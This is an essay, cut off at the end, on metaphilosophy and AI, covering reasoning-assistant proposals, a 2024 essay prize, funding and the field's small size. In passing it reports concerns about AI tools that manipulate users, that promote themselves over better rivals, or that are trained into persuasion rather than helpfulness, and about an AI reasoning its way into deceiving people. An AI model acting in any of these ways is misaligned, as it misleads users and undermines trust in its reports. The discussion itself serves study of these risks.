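Forethought doesn't report any trial in which people who used one of these tools reasoned better than people who didn't. It thinks simple versions of some tools would be useful because many people already use chatbots in similar ways. It also acknowledges that dedicated tools might be no better than ordinary chatbots, in which case the best strategy would be to influence the companies that make the chatbots.

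The closest thing to a measured benefit is the 2022 experiment in which people found more flaws in a summary when they had a model's criticisms. But they could check each criticism against the original text. The result also covers only the flaws they found with help, and they may have been no better at finding flaws on their own afterwards.

Researchers could run a more informative trial by giving some people a new tool, others an ordinary chatbot, and others no help. They would ask participants to find known errors in arguments, then test everyone again a month later without help. This would show whether the tool improves people's reasoning or only their answers while they use it. Both could be valuable, but people who only get better answers depend on the tool staying reliable.

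Forethought suggests judging such tools by what users think after careful reflection rather than by their immediate reactions. This would probably catch advice that people regret the next morning, but it would miss a coach that had permanently convinced the official of a mistaken view of shrimp, because she would still be grateful for the advice.

### Questions without an agreed method

Factual tools can help the official a lot by showing her that the survey asked a different question, what biologists know about shrimp nerves, and which of her options depend on whether shrimp suffer. But they can't settle whether reacting to injury is enough for suffering. If philosophers disagree about that, an accurate record of every source will include the disagreement without resolving it.

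Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from early 2026, accepts much of this problem. As AI takes over more research and development, anyone with enough computing power may be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. The hard part will then be making sure that the tools lead people towards the truth and that people trust the right ones. Forecasters can compare a tool's predictions with what happens, but Forethought considers conceptual research the most worrying case, because people are poor at telling, in the moment, whether an explanation clarifies something or only feels satisfying. A developer who trains an AI on the answers people find helpful could easily end up with one that is persuasive rather than helpful.

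Forethought uses the term *epistemic misalignment* for tools that steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing. People who relied on such tools might hand the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat digital minds that are. Forethought connects this danger with Dai's writing on metaphilosophy and agrees that it is a crucial concern. It wants researchers to study how current tools fail and to work out what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated on questions with no known answers, but it has no clear picture of the solution. Building reasoning tools therefore still requires some of the work Dai is asking for, at least if the tools are meant to help with philosophy.

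### Assistants that make judgement worse

An assistant that has a user's trust and can draw on her worries and tone of voice could easily manipulate her. Forethought calls tools that manipulate or constrain people "fallen angels". A tool could also do unintended harm if people lose the ability to think critically. Or a mediocre tool might win people's trust early and keep recommending itself over better rivals.

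Forethought thinks such effects could reinforce themselves. People with good reasoning tools find it easier to recognise and build better ones, while people with bad tools find it harder to see what is wrong with them. Some cults have kept members from noticing such flaws by cutting them off from sceptical friends and relatives. Distorting people's beliefs over a long period used to take many willing helpers, but AI could do that work cheaply.

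Forethought concludes that people should start building good tools early. One worry is that everyone will get stuck with bad early tools. Forethought replies that some tool will come first anyway, and that if cautious developers hold back, less cautious ones will get the advantage of being first. This argument is persuasive for products that companies are already racing to sell, but less so for an AI adviser on moral philosophy, which might not exist for years unless a cautious group built it.

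Other replies concern design. *The Metacognition Paradox* (Forshaw, 2026) argues that people who work with AI have to monitor its reasoning as well as their own, but current tools remove much of what normally helps them do so. Its design principles include asking for the user's ideas before generating anything, showing the AI's reasoning and uncertainty, and pausing at decision points. Microsoft also wants AI to challenge users with argument maps, probing questions and alternative views. It warns that users will get frustrated if there is too much friction and ignore it if there is too little.

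Before the AI gives its view, the official can write down how likely she thinks it is that shrimp suffer. Later, she can see how far the AI has moved her and ask what changed her mind. This won't tell her whether the AI's argument was good. A company that sells the tool may also be tempted to drop this step if customers prefer quick answers.

Outside checks would help with that temptation. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* distinguishes making AI better at finding the truth from making sure people trust its findings the right amount. It suggests an independent organisation to evaluate how truthful popular AI systems are. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that the developers with the most money may not have the best incentives, so smaller organisations could test the tools that larger ones build. Auditors could easily catch a tool that misquotes a survey,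 but they might not agree on what a fair presentation would be, so they would have more trouble with a tool that always presents the case against shrimp suffering a little more sympathetically.

### Who would use them

The people who most need a reflection coach may be the least willing to use one. Forethought is particularly concerned about decision-makers in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots can affect everyone else. A commenter on Forethought's account of the dangers thought motivation might be most of the difficulty. People who feel threatened often care more about showing loyalty to their group than about getting things right, and better tools for checking claims won't help people who don't want to use them.

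Groups may also use the tools in ways that harm others. In Forethought's *AI for Civilizational Sanity*, Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss whether coordination tools are more likely to produce healthy cooperation or collusion. An AI that helps an ethics committee agree on a policy could also help a few companies agree on prices.

Forethought suggests that developers look for their first users in organisations that badly want to avoid expensive mistakes, perhaps in finance, law or healthcare. These customers would give developers money and a lot of feedback. But they would mostly pay for help with contracts, trades and diagnoses, so someone else would probably have to pay for tools that help people think about digital minds.

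## Prizes, fellowships and grants

Donors have funded some work on AI and philosophy, mostly in small amounts or for a few months at a time. The funding closest to metaphilosophy was the prize money for an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, which AI Impacts hosted in 2024.

### The 2024 competition

Cotton-Barratt announced the competition on 16 April 2024 and set a deadline of 14 July. He acknowledged that this was a short time for a thoroughly researched paper. He mainly had in mind essays of 500 to 5,000 words, but would also have accepted a fictional business plan for a company working on the problem.

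AI Impacts received 90 entries, and only one was obviously just the work of a language model. Cotton-Barratt had planned a first prize of $10,000, a second of $5,000 and $10,000 in smaller awards. But the judges agreed more about which four entries were best than about how to rank them, so the organizers divided $20,000 among those four according to the judges' average views. They split the remaining $5,000 into ten runner-up prizes of $500.

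| Winner | Prize | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Rudolf Laine | $7,000 | How wisdom differs from intelligence, and how AI will affect it |
| Thane Ruthenis | $6,000 | Formal definitions of philosophy and wisdom |
| Chris Leong | $4,000 | Ways to train wise AI advisers |
| Gabriel Recchia | $3,000 | Datasets for skills such as finding errors |

The judges were the philosophers David Manley and Bradford Saad; Linh Chi Nguyen, who studies how AIs make decisions; and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit. Wei Dai, the subject's main advocate, was going to be the fifth judge but withdrew because of timing problems.

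Saad and Nguyen both urged people to read Ruthenis's essay critically. Saad thought that Ruthenis was bold partly because he gave up caution, and that he theorized about philosophy without showing much familiarity with its history. Nguyen had reservations about highly conceptual work like Ruthenis's and Laine's, because it would take a long time to have any practical effect.

Saad said he would rather encourage sensible, fairly straightforward proposals like Recchia's than attempts at theoretical insight, yet Recchia received less than half as much as Laine. Nguyen liked Recchia's proposal but thought it lacked detail, since anyone building the datasets would have to work out their contents almost from scratch. A competition rewards what an entry already contains, which puts a plan for future work at a disadvantage.

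Several runners-up proposed tools for philosophers. Richard Yetter Chappell suggested an AI-made map of the philosophical literature that would show which objections nobody has answered, so that philosophers could earn credit for filling the gaps. Maximilian Noichl tried something similar in a pilot study of writing on the philosophy of AI. Paal Kvarberg had built prototypes of a tool that represents a person's beliefs as a network of probabilities to show how much support each premise has. Nguyen thought Chappell's ideas would improve philosophy but weren't the most relevant to making advanced AI go well.

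### Laine on wisdom

Laine thinks a lot of wisdom comes from *amortized optimization*, which means solving a problem by drawing on work already done. He contrasts it with *direct optimization', in which a thinker searches through the options on the spot. A chess program optimizes directly when it examines thousands of possible continuations before each move. A neural network trained on millions of games can pick a move without searching, because its training has distilled those games into a rule.

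People also rely on distilled experience. Laine's example is arrow-making among the Fuegians of South America, which takes 14 steps, seven tools and six materials. No single person could have invented the process, but anyone who grows up there can learn it. He describes a wise person as someone who is good at using distilled experience to produce more of it.

If AI speeds up change, old results may go out of date too quickly to be useful. Laine built a simple model to examine this. Let *D* be the amount of thinking the world does in a year and *S* the stock of past results that still apply. In one version, *D* grows at a steady rate *g* and old results lose their relevance at a steady rate *k*. In the long run this gives:

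*S* ÷ *D* = 1 ÷ (*g* + *k*)

If thinking grows by 2% a year and results lose 3% of their relevance a year, the stock is worth 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years of current thinking. If AI raises growth to 30%, the stock is worth about three years, so stored results matter less but still matter. In the other versions Laine tried, the ratio also levelled off or rose in the long run, and never fell to zero. He warns that the model is less useful for the period just after a very sudden jump in AI ability. It also takes the rate *k* as given, though AI might make old results go stale faster.

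Saad found that the distinction explained much of the difference between wisdom and intelligence. Manley disagreed, pointing out that following an inherited practice is only sometimes wise, and that some ideas survive because they spread easily, whether or not they help anyone. In his view, the wise arrow-maker knows that many generations have tested the method and that she is unlikely to improve on it, while a foolish one copies whatever her elders did.

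Laine replies with the example of manioc, a root that slowly poisons people unless they prepare it laboriously. Someone who demanded a reason for each step might find a quicker method that seemed to work, teach it to his friends, and fall ill twenty years later without learning why. Trusting a tradition that nobody can explain can therefore be sensible.

But the manioc tradition deserves trust only because people who prepared the root badly did worse over the generations, and no tradition about digital minds has been tested that way. Amortized optimization is therefore likely to help least with the new questions that worry Dai. Laine himself thinks AI will have trouble correcting strategic errors that come from a wrong paradigm.

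Manley advised Laine's readers to also read Oscar Delaney's runner-up essay, *Tentatively against making AIs wise*, as a counterweight. Delaney thinks of wisdom as the ability to form good views intuitively. Since other people have to take intuitions on faith, he would prefer early advanced AIs to reason carefully in steps that a human can check.

### Sparks on moral judgement

Sparks, another runner-up, argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that an AI able to help with almost anything can't be good unless it makes its own moral judgements. For him, this takes more than acting as some moral theory recommends. An AI that took "right" to mean "maximizes welfare" couldn't ask whether maximizing welfare is right. People can ask whether any of their goals is right, and Sparks calls this ability to step back from one's motives *reflective distance*.

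He thinks moral judgements are puzzling in two ways. First, they resemble beliefs because people try to get them right, but they also resemble desires because they move people to act. Second, an act is always right because of some ordinary fact about it, such as that it keeps a promise, but "right" doesn't mean "keeps a promise", since it is sometimes right to break one.

His main argument starts from the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then lost his food and his daughter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story to show that any fixed goal can have terrible results. Russell proposes an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them by watching people.

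Sparks thinks this avoids only part of the problem, because people can prefer terrible things. Russell answers that a sadist's preferences will count for less because they conflict with his victim's. But if a million people each slightly enjoyed watching one man suffer, their combined enjoyment might outweigh his pain. Sparks thinks evil preferences should count for nothing, even if everyone shares them.

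He then asks whether *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI receives numerical rewards for its actions and learns to maximize them, could produce an AI that makes moral judgements. An AI with a fixed reward cannot step back and question it. Russell's AI begins with some doubt about what to maximize, but after enough observation it may become certain and stop questioning its goal. Sparks therefore wants the uncertainty to persist, but he doesn't know what would sustain it, how an AI should act on it, or whether probabilities can express it. Reinforcement learning also tends to describe actions too simply. A weak move in chess might be a blunder, a kindness to a child or part of a hustle, depending on the player's intention.

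Nguyen strongly disagreed with this last part of the essay. She doubted that uncertainty has much to do with moral reflection, and she didn't accept Sparks's reasons for preferring reinforcement learning to training on examples. Sparks adjusted the framing before publication. Her doubt about uncertainty seems justified, because an AI could remain uncertain about its goals forever without being any good at deciding which to keep. Reflective distance is also risky, because an honest AI would need some distance from its own honesty to reason its way into deceiving people, as Carlsmith fears. Sparks acknowledges that some people would prefer machines that pursue only the goals people give them.

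### What the entrants did next

Recchia's *FindTheFlaws* is the most substantial research by any of the four main winners that follows directly from a winning essay. But the final version of his essay already linked to a practical project to build datasets, so he might well have done the work without the prize.

Leong did the most to turn his essay into a continuing programme. He led a project on wise AI advisers at the January to April 2025 session of AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on AI risk. At the end of May he started a weekly series of posts, Wise AI Wednesdays, hoping to make the subject a recognized part of AI safety. Over the next two weeks he posted a list of potentially useful projects and a reminder of an older post about automating wisdom and philosophy. He then continued the research, titled "The Case for Wise AI Advisors", as a technical governance fellow, according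 to ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*.

That was support for one summer, not a permanent job. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* mentions that some of that year's projects led to published papers, follow-up grants or full-time work in AI safety, but the camp ran a wide range of projects, including several on pausing AI.

After his three essays on wisdom, Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, turned to subjects closer to economics and politics than to metaphilosophy. He wrote an essay arguing that capital will by default matter more than ever after human-level AI arrives, and then a series called *The Intelligence Curse*.

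### Fellowships and longer grants

Other programmes have paid philosophers to work on AI for longer than an essay requires. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a philosophy fellowship in 2023. CAIS lists the fellowship's output as including Mitchell Barrington's draft "Absolutist AI", an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini that some AIs may have wellbeing, and a paper by four philosophers on why language models can't replace human research participants. The fellowship also led to a call for papers for a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

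This is a lot of work for a single year, and it shows that philosophers will work on AI when someone supports them. But most of it addresses philosophical questions *about* AI. A philosopher can argue well that an AI has wellbeing without studying how humans or AIs should reason about such questions.

*Retrospective* describes a broader programme, the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, which for three months paired researchers from fields that study complex and intelligent behaviour with mentors in AI alignment. The organizers believed that many kinds of expertise outside computer science could help reduce AI risk. A philosopher of mind would fit the programme fairly easily, but someone who studies philosophical method would have to persuade a mentor that the subject belongs in it.

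Forethought, which interviewed Dai and hosted Bentham's Bulldog as a visiting scholar, is more open to metaphilosophy.

The closest example of sustained support comes from decision theory, the field Dai left for metaphilosophy. In 2025, a researcher working on AI safety and decision theory obtained funding for that year and 2026 (*Understanding Trust project update*). A grant of this length gives a researcher time to try another idea if the first one fails.

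The essay competition was small by comparison. Its entire prize fund would have paid for only one of the Future of Life Foundation's 12-week fellowships at the lowest rate.

A shortage of money may not be the main obstacle, though. In 2023 Connor Leahy listed the lack of funding among his practical reasons for not working on metaphilosophy. But when Dai asked the managers of a fund for long-term projects that September whether they had rejected promising proposals on the subject, one of them couldn't recall receiving any. The closest were a few applications about unusual uses of decision theory. Researchers may be holding back applications because they expect to be turned down, and the lack of applications may in turn be why funders don't set money aside.

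### What a prize can buy

The competition produced a lot of writing for a prize fund of $25,000, or about $278 per entry. If each of the 90 entries took a week of full-time work, which is only a guess, the organizers got 90 weeks of work for that money. Most of the work was unpaid, since 76 entries won nothing.

But 90 people working for a week each can't do what one person could do in 90 weeks, because most of them have to start from the beginning and nobody has time to find out that a promising approach fails. Stuhlmüller's comments fit this. He hoped for work that advanced the relevant concepts, was soundly reasoned, and connected with experiments or working systems, but he thought the essays had on average only one to one and a half of these three features. He suggested that someone could take almost any of the essays and develop whichever features it lacked.

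Stuhlmüller also noticed that none of the essays seemed to directly answer some of the best questions in the announcement, especially those about planning ahead and the field's institutions. Cotton-Barratt had asked which institutions should house the research and how to sustain the field. These questions bear directly on what a funder should do next, but someone who has never run a research programme may struggle to answer them in a short essay.

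Saad became more confident that big theoretical insights about automating philosophy are extremely hard to reach, and more optimistic about narrower work. He would like senior philosophers such as David Chalmers, Alan Hájek and Timothy Williamson to attempt the large questions with AI researchers, while people earlier in their careers build tests, datasets and tools. A $500 prize is unlikely to draw a senior philosopher away from other work, but it might encourage a graduate student to build a small test.

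In 2023, a year before the competition, Dai had considered starting a prize or grant programme himself. He wrote in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that he wasn't inclined to, partly out of inertia and unfamiliarity with such things. He was unsure whether the money would achieve anything, and he feared attracting people who weren't top-calibre thinkers. He also thought that paying to promote his ideas would send the wrong signal, because they ought to attract attention on their merits. He said he was open to changing his mind.

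The competition removes some of these worries. AI Impacts and its donors could offer prizes without seeming to promote one man's ideas, and the judges found enough good work to award all the money. His doubt about the return is harder to dismiss. Leong and Recchia both kept working on their subjects, but a prize for a finished essay does not oblige anyone to continue.

One commenter suggested that Dai hire an organizer and hold regular retreats, where he could meet clear thinkers and perhaps form a research group. An organizer of AI Safety Camp invited him to propose a topic. Either the retreats or the camp would have let him see how people think over several days or weeks, which is probably a better basis for deciding whether to support them than one polished essay.

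A funder could also use a competition to find promising people and then pay one or two of them for a year. Cotton-Barratt told entrants that the organizers might contact them about conferences or research positions. At the end of the year, the funder would have to decide whether to renew the grant. The fund manager who answered Dai was interested in metaphilosophy but confused about how anyone could tell whether a researcher was making substantive progress on it.

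## Why so few researchers work on it

If fund managers can't tell whether a researcher in metaphilosophy is making progress, that would help explain why few people try to make a career of it. There are other explanations for the shortage, and some have little to do with the subject itself. It also takes some work to establish how few researchers there are.

### Counting the field

Annual surveys of technical AI safety research give a rough picture. The first, from November 2023, is among the posts that link to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, so whoever compiled it had come across the subject. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) has no heading for metaphilosophy, only a cross-reference to Leong's wisdom explosion. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a project of Arb Research that sorts about 800 links by research agenda, has no entry for metaphilosophy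 either. This is how many outputs, mostly papers and posts, it lists for some related subjects and for two large empirical ones:

| Subject | Outputs, December 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Metaphilosophy | no entry |
| Kosoy's theory of agents | 6 |
| Agent foundations, including decision theory | 10 |
| Natural abstractions | 10 |
| Written rules and constitutions for models | 11 |
| Training a model's character | 13 |
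| Sparse coding, a way of reading a model's internal workings | 44 |
| Attacks on current models to expose their faults | 57 |

These figures are approximate. The same paper can appear under several headings, and a commenter from the company AE Studio complained that the section on its work listed papers that don't exist.

The surveys could also easily miss a philosopher working alone. The 2024 edition left out exploratory research that had no manifesto. It also left out Steve Byrnes, the only person under his heading the year before, until he pointed this out. Its estimate for another small group was one to ten full-time researchers, and the group's leader put the figure at two. The 2025 edition acknowledges that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", and it deliberately left out strategy and AI rights, which attract many philosophers.

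Few philosophers are in a position to do the work. In an October 2025 discussion with Dai (in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord guessed that maybe 50 philosophers engage with effective altruism or AI safety at all. He thought the other 99% of academic philosophers hadn't heard of the questions Dai wants them to study.

There seems to be no public count of the philosophers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Dai knew only of Askell, at Anthropic, but another philosopher who had moved into AI safety full time told him that at least a few were working on alignment there. At Google DeepMind, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel was publishing on values and alignment by 2020. So Dai's count was too low, but the number is probably still small compared with the size of these companies. Of the philosophers at Anthropic, Carlsmith has probably written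 most directly about how an AI should do philosophy.

Oxford used to have two institutes that might have welcomed such work. One was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. The university's Faculty of Philosophy told the institute to stop hiring and raising money, then announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* notes that the reasons for the freeze are not public, so the closure is poor evidence of what the faculty thought of the research.

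In the discussion under *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the writer Gwern named the Global Priorities Institute as the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford. That institute also closed, at the end of July 2025, although Open Philanthropy had recommended grants of £2,395,000 to support its running costs. It sorted its philosophy papers under headings such as decision theory, political philosophy and digital minds, but had no heading for philosophical method. The two closures therefore probably hurt metaphilosophy more by removing places where people could have worked on it than by ending existing research.

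The count rises quickly under a broader definition. It could include people who train a model's character, because they have to decide how the model should handle moral disagreement. It could also include researchers in AI ethics and in *macrostrategy*, the study of how civilization should handle large changes such as advanced AI, because they face unfamiliar moral questions. One more researcher adds 20% to the effort if the field consists of five people, and 2% if it consists of Ord's 50 philosophers. The 2025 survey estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on adjusting how models behave, and if they all count, one more researcher adds less than 0.2%.

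The narrow count seems fairer for Dai's project, because someone can write good rules for how a model discusses abortion without studying what makes a philosophical argument good. But Carlsmith's proposals overlap with character training, so anyone working on them would join a larger field.

### Four people who work on something else

Dai has asked people in AI safety about this, mostly in private, and his 2023 post describes the positions of four of them without giving their names:

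- Person A is fairly confident that the first human-level AI will get far ahead of its rivals. If it is aligned, it can quickly work out how to make digital copies of human minds, and then leave philosophical questions to the copies.
- Person B thinks it won't be very hard to make AIs philosophically competent. B has an unpublished idea for doing it, is pretty sure it will work, and is too busy to write it up or discuss it.
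- Person C spends most of the time on other safety work but will at least keep metaphilosophy in the back of their mind.
- Person D agrees that the problem is important and too neglected, but has a comparative advantage in making AIs try to do what their users want.

Person A's position is a version of the black-box route, and it depends on a single developer getting a big lead. If several developers reach that point together, each may be unwilling to wait while digital philosophers deliberate. Dai's objection to the black-box route also applies, since A would trust the copies without understanding how they reach their conclusions.

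If B is right, writing up the idea might be the most useful thing B could do all year. If B is wrong, other people could find the mistakes. Dai has often found that a promising approach to a philosophical problem only led to new problems. B may be assuming that someone else will have the same idea before anyone needs it.

D's reason justifies D's own choice. If ten engineers would each achieve five times as much in alignment as in metaphilosophy, all ten could sensibly choose alignment, and nobody would be working on metaphilosophy. But this doesn't explain why nobody has recruited an eleventh person with different skills.

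In Dai's account, none of the four told him that the problem was hopeless or incoherent. They are only four people he knows, and they may have been polite because he cares about the subject. But B thinks the problem is fairly easy and D thinks more people should work on it, so not all of them stayed away because they expected the work to fail.

### Oddness, institutions and urgency

Besides objecting that the subject is too vague, Connor Leahy said in his reply to Dai's post that people who advocate strange ideas lose credibility they could use to promote more practical ones. When Dai asked whether the topic was really that strange, and whether talking about it had ever backfired on him, Leahy didn't describe a particular case. He told Dai to imagine explaining to a politician worried about job losses, or a woman worried about her pension, that future superintelligences must reason correctly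 about alien gods in mathematical space. He admitted that he was exaggerating for comic effect.

This probably explains why campaigners avoid the subject in public. It is a weaker explanation for AI safety researchers, who already discuss digital minds and bargains with distant agents among themselves. A researcher could also make the work sound less strange by describing it as, for example, finding out whether people should trust an AI's moral advice.

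Leahy also pointed out that there were no good institutions, norms or groups for such work. Dai replied that this was an opportunity. Leahy agreed, and said that in Dai's place he would start by building a company or institution, because it would test his abilities and grow in influence over time. But founding an institution takes different skills from studying philosophical method, and Dai had already said that he was reluctant even to run a prize. Without existing institutions to hire them, young researchers who want a job will probably go elsewhere.

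Leahy's most important practical reason is urgency. In 2023 he thought people would die without very rapid progress on regulation and AI safety, so he considered metaphilosophy important but less urgent. Anyone who shares that view has a clear reason to work on something else. Urgency is a less convincing reason for the rest of the field, since many safety researchers work on theory that won't be useful for years either.

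### Dai's exchange with Ord

Dai's discussion with Ord began with Ord's series of essays on AI scaling, which is how AI performance improves as developers use more computing power. Dai said Ord might have been wrong to work on this, because someone without philosophical training would soon have done the same empirical work, and humanity has very few professional philosophers who worry about AI risk. Another commenter doubted that anyone else would have done it, because nobody else seemed to be publishing such analysis, which puzzled Ord too.

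Ord said he wasn't sure he was using his time well. He split his research about evenly between scaling and more philosophical work on existential risk and the long-term future. He could show progress much more easily on scaling, and more people seemed to want the results. He suspected the philosophical work was generally more important, and thought demand was a poor guide to importance. But his job at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative required some legible research that a reasonable number of people found useful. He also worked far better when he knew where to start on a problem, and each essay on scaling brought objections that led him to the next one.

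Someone who thinks philosophical work is probably more important can still have good reasons to spend half his time on something else. The pressure to do so is likely to be greater for a philosopher without Ord's reputation. Suppose she has a two-year contract and needs four publications to get another. If she studies philosophical method and finds after 18 months that her approach doesn't work, she has six months left to write four papers on something else.

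Dai then asked why so few philosophers work on alignment or closely with people who do. In 2019 he had published a list of alignment problems that philosophers might help with. Several told him that the list was helpful or that they would consider working on something from it, but six years later he knew of no concrete results. He had hoped that many philosophers would take up the work once advanced AI was visibly closer, or that a civilization-wide safety effort would enlist them, but he says nearly the opposite has happened.

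Ord answered that most academic philosophers would probably stay in their own areas even if they heard about these problems. It usually takes hours of conversation to have any chance of changing someone's life's work, and this is especially hard for an outsider to the field. Of the 50 or so philosophers who already engage with AI safety or effective altruism, some work on related questions, and some have left philosophy for other work such as alignment. Others either haven't seen Dai's list or aren't convinced its problems are the best use of their time.

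Ord added that philosophers see few credible signs that the work is important, that people in the field deeply want it, or that anyone would use it in deciding how to deploy AI, and he thinks there isn't much desire for it. A philosopher who wanted to affect deployment would have to meet the right people and persuade them to take the work seriously, as well as do the work, which is a lot to ask of someone trained to write papers. This difficulty may also keep demand low, because AI researchers who have never seen a useful result from philosophy have no particular reason to ask for one. Dai's later advice to make obscure problems legible is partly a response to this, and Ord told Dai he thought such work was "robustly high value".

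The philosopher who had moved into AI safety full time gave Dai a more discouraging answer. This person had seriously considered working on questions from Dai's list, such as what correct philosophical reasoning is, but decided against it. Academic philosophers already study many of them. To understand the debate on any one question, a newcomer has to think hard about at least ten papers, and probably many more. Answering one would probably take a book that few people would read, and the author might still not be confident in the answer.

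Even a confident author would struggle to convince others. In population ethics and decision theory, philosophers have proved that every possible answer has some unwelcome consequence, and they disagree about which consequence to accept. Derek Parfit spent decades on his book *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, and persuaded very few of his colleagues. The philosopher who told Dai this blamed much of the failure on basic intuitions that neither side could argue the other out of.

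This is the clearest case in the exchange of a qualified person who looked at the problems, judged them intractable and chose something else. But Parfit was mostly trying to find the right answers in ethics. Someone could learn from his failure which kinds of argument ever change a philosopher's mind, which would be a small contribution to metaphilosophy. The result might interest neither ethicists nor AI developers, however, so the career problem would remain.

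### Influence of the field's founders

Dai also blames Eliezer Yudkowsky's influence on the early field. He says early researchers came to believe, from Yudkowsky, that *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true, was solved, and that decision theory was the most important philosophical problem still open. According to Dai, they also came to believe that academic philosophers weren't very good at their jobs and that philosophical problems weren't that hard, so alignment researchers could solve whichever ones they needed to while building a safe AI.

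Dai admits that he may not have argued hard enough against these views because he benefited from them. He was already interested in decision theory, and he had found a community that considered it central and took his ideas seriously. Kosoy, who is confident in theoretical computer science, rejects part of this account. She warns against being so sceptical that half-formed ideas never get a chance to develop.

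Decision theory gives Dai's explanation some support. It is about as abstract as metaphilosophy and just as far from anything a customer would pay for, but it attracted a small research community after Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, endorsed it. It also offered precise puzzles, which must have helped. The explanation fits AI safety less well today. Many of the hundreds of people who adjust models at AI companies came from machine learning, and they would probably have ignored metaphilosophy whatever Yudkowsky had written.

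Founder effects may still influence whom the companies think they need. Dai had compared them to a fusion company that employs no physicists, and he told Ord he thinks the real situation is worse, because a fusion engineer can at least learn settled physics, while alignment researchers have no settled ethics or metaphilosophy to learn. He also speculated that companies might avoid philosophers because of their record in bioethics. His example is the ban on trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19 to test vaccines, although Britain did begin infecting volunteers for research in 2021. If that is the companies' reason, Dai thinks they should conclude that civilization isn't ready for advanced AI, not that alignment researchers can rely on their own philosophy.

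### AI welfare as a test

AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to protect. It sounds odd to outsiders, has no agreed method, and doesn't obviously earn anyone money. If those features were enough to keep researchers away, AI welfare should have about as few researchers as metaphilosophy.

But it has grown. The Global Priorities Institute lists nine philosophy papers under "Digital Minds", as well as psychological studies of what experts and the public believe about conscious AI. One of the nine, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), has ten authors, including the well-known philosopher David Chalmers. Another author, Kyle Fish, joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on model welfare, and the company announced a research programme on it in 2025.

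So oddness and the lack of a method can't fully explain metaphilosophy's neglect. AI welfare had advantages that metaphilosophy lacks. Philosophers of mind and animal ethicists could move into it without abandoning their expertise. They could also survey people, or compare AI systems with scientific theories of consciousness. A company can take precautions, such as letting its model leave abusive conversations, without knowing whether the model is conscious. People who worry about AI welfare can also point to the AI system as a possible victim, while bad philosophical reasoning has no particular victim until somebody acts on it.

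Researchers in metaphilosophy could copy some of this. They could propose a short list of tests for a company to run before it lets a model advise people on moral questions. The company could use these tests before anyone had a general theory of philosophical reasoning. Philosophers with experience in judging arguments could help design them without starting their careers again.

AI welfare research has gained staff and money, although researchers still can't answer its main question, whether any AI system is conscious. This shows that a philosophical problem can attract people while it remains unsolved, but not that metaphilosophy is tractable.

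### Blind spot or sound judgement

A small field could mean that people have overlooked a good opportunity, or that they have examined it and rightly decided that the work would fail. The size of the field is only weak evidence for either. For illustration, suppose someone starts out thinking that the chance that research on metaphilosophy would succeed is 50%. She thinks the field would be this empty 40% of the time if the research were promising and 80% of the time if it were hopeless. When she finds that it is empty, her estimate should fall to

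0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3.

Then she learns about short contracts, closed institutes and AI researchers who don't ask for the work. She now thinks the field would be empty 80% of the time even if the research were promising, and 90% of the time if it were hopeless. Her estimate falls only from 50% to about 47%, because these other reasons to stay away make an empty field almost as likely when the research is promising.

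Dai's and Ord's accounts fit the second set of figures better. Most philosophers have never heard of the problem, so they can't have judged it. Person B considers it easy, person D considers it neglected, and Ord suspects that philosophical work is generally more important than the work people ask him for more often. That looks more like a blind spot than a shared judgement, though it seems to be mainly an institutional one, since several of the individuals know about the problem.

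The better evidence that the work might fail comes from the few people who have examined it. Leahy thinks it can't succeed without more contact with reality, and the philosopher who considered Dai's list expected years of work to convince almost nobody. Dai himself had made little progress in about ten years. This record is discouraging, but it is short, and Dai was working mostly alone.

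## Whether progress could be recognized without known answers

Metaphilosophy researchers and developers who train AI to do philosophy need a way to tell whether they are making progress. In most fields, they could compare their results with *ground truth*, an independently known right answer, but nobody has one for questions like the moral status of digital minds. Benchmarks can detect when a reasoner misses known errors or contradicts itself, but a reasoner could pass them all and still be wrong about the questions that matter most.

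### Delayed feedback and no feedback

Carlsmith pointed out that forecasters can practise on easier cases, whereas ethical theories never get a result to be checked against. Safety arguments are more like forecasts in this respect. A company can't safely test an argument that its next model won't kill everyone by releasing the model, but it can check how many safety arguments for less dangerous systems held up after release.

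In ethics, the nearest equivalent to known answers is the history of opinion, which shows where people came to agree but not whether they were right. A theory of philosophical method has the same difficulty. It would be impressive if such a theory could pick out, from the journals of 1950, the arguments that philosophers had abandoned by 2000, but it might only be predicting which arguments would go out of fashion, rather than which were wrong.

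A commenter on Forethought's newsletter thinks this contrast is overstated. Bentham's Bulldog had said we know that stars still exist after moving beyond the edge of the visible universe, though nobody can verify it. The commenter replied that people know this from evidence, since well-tested physics implies that the edge depends only on how fast things recede and how fast light travels, and that ethics is no different. This is a more careful version of Connor Leahy's demand for contact with reality, but the comparison is weak on the key point. Physics connects the unseen stars to things astronomers can measure, whereas two people can agree about every measurement ever made and still disagree about whether equality matters in itself.

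### The escalating ladder

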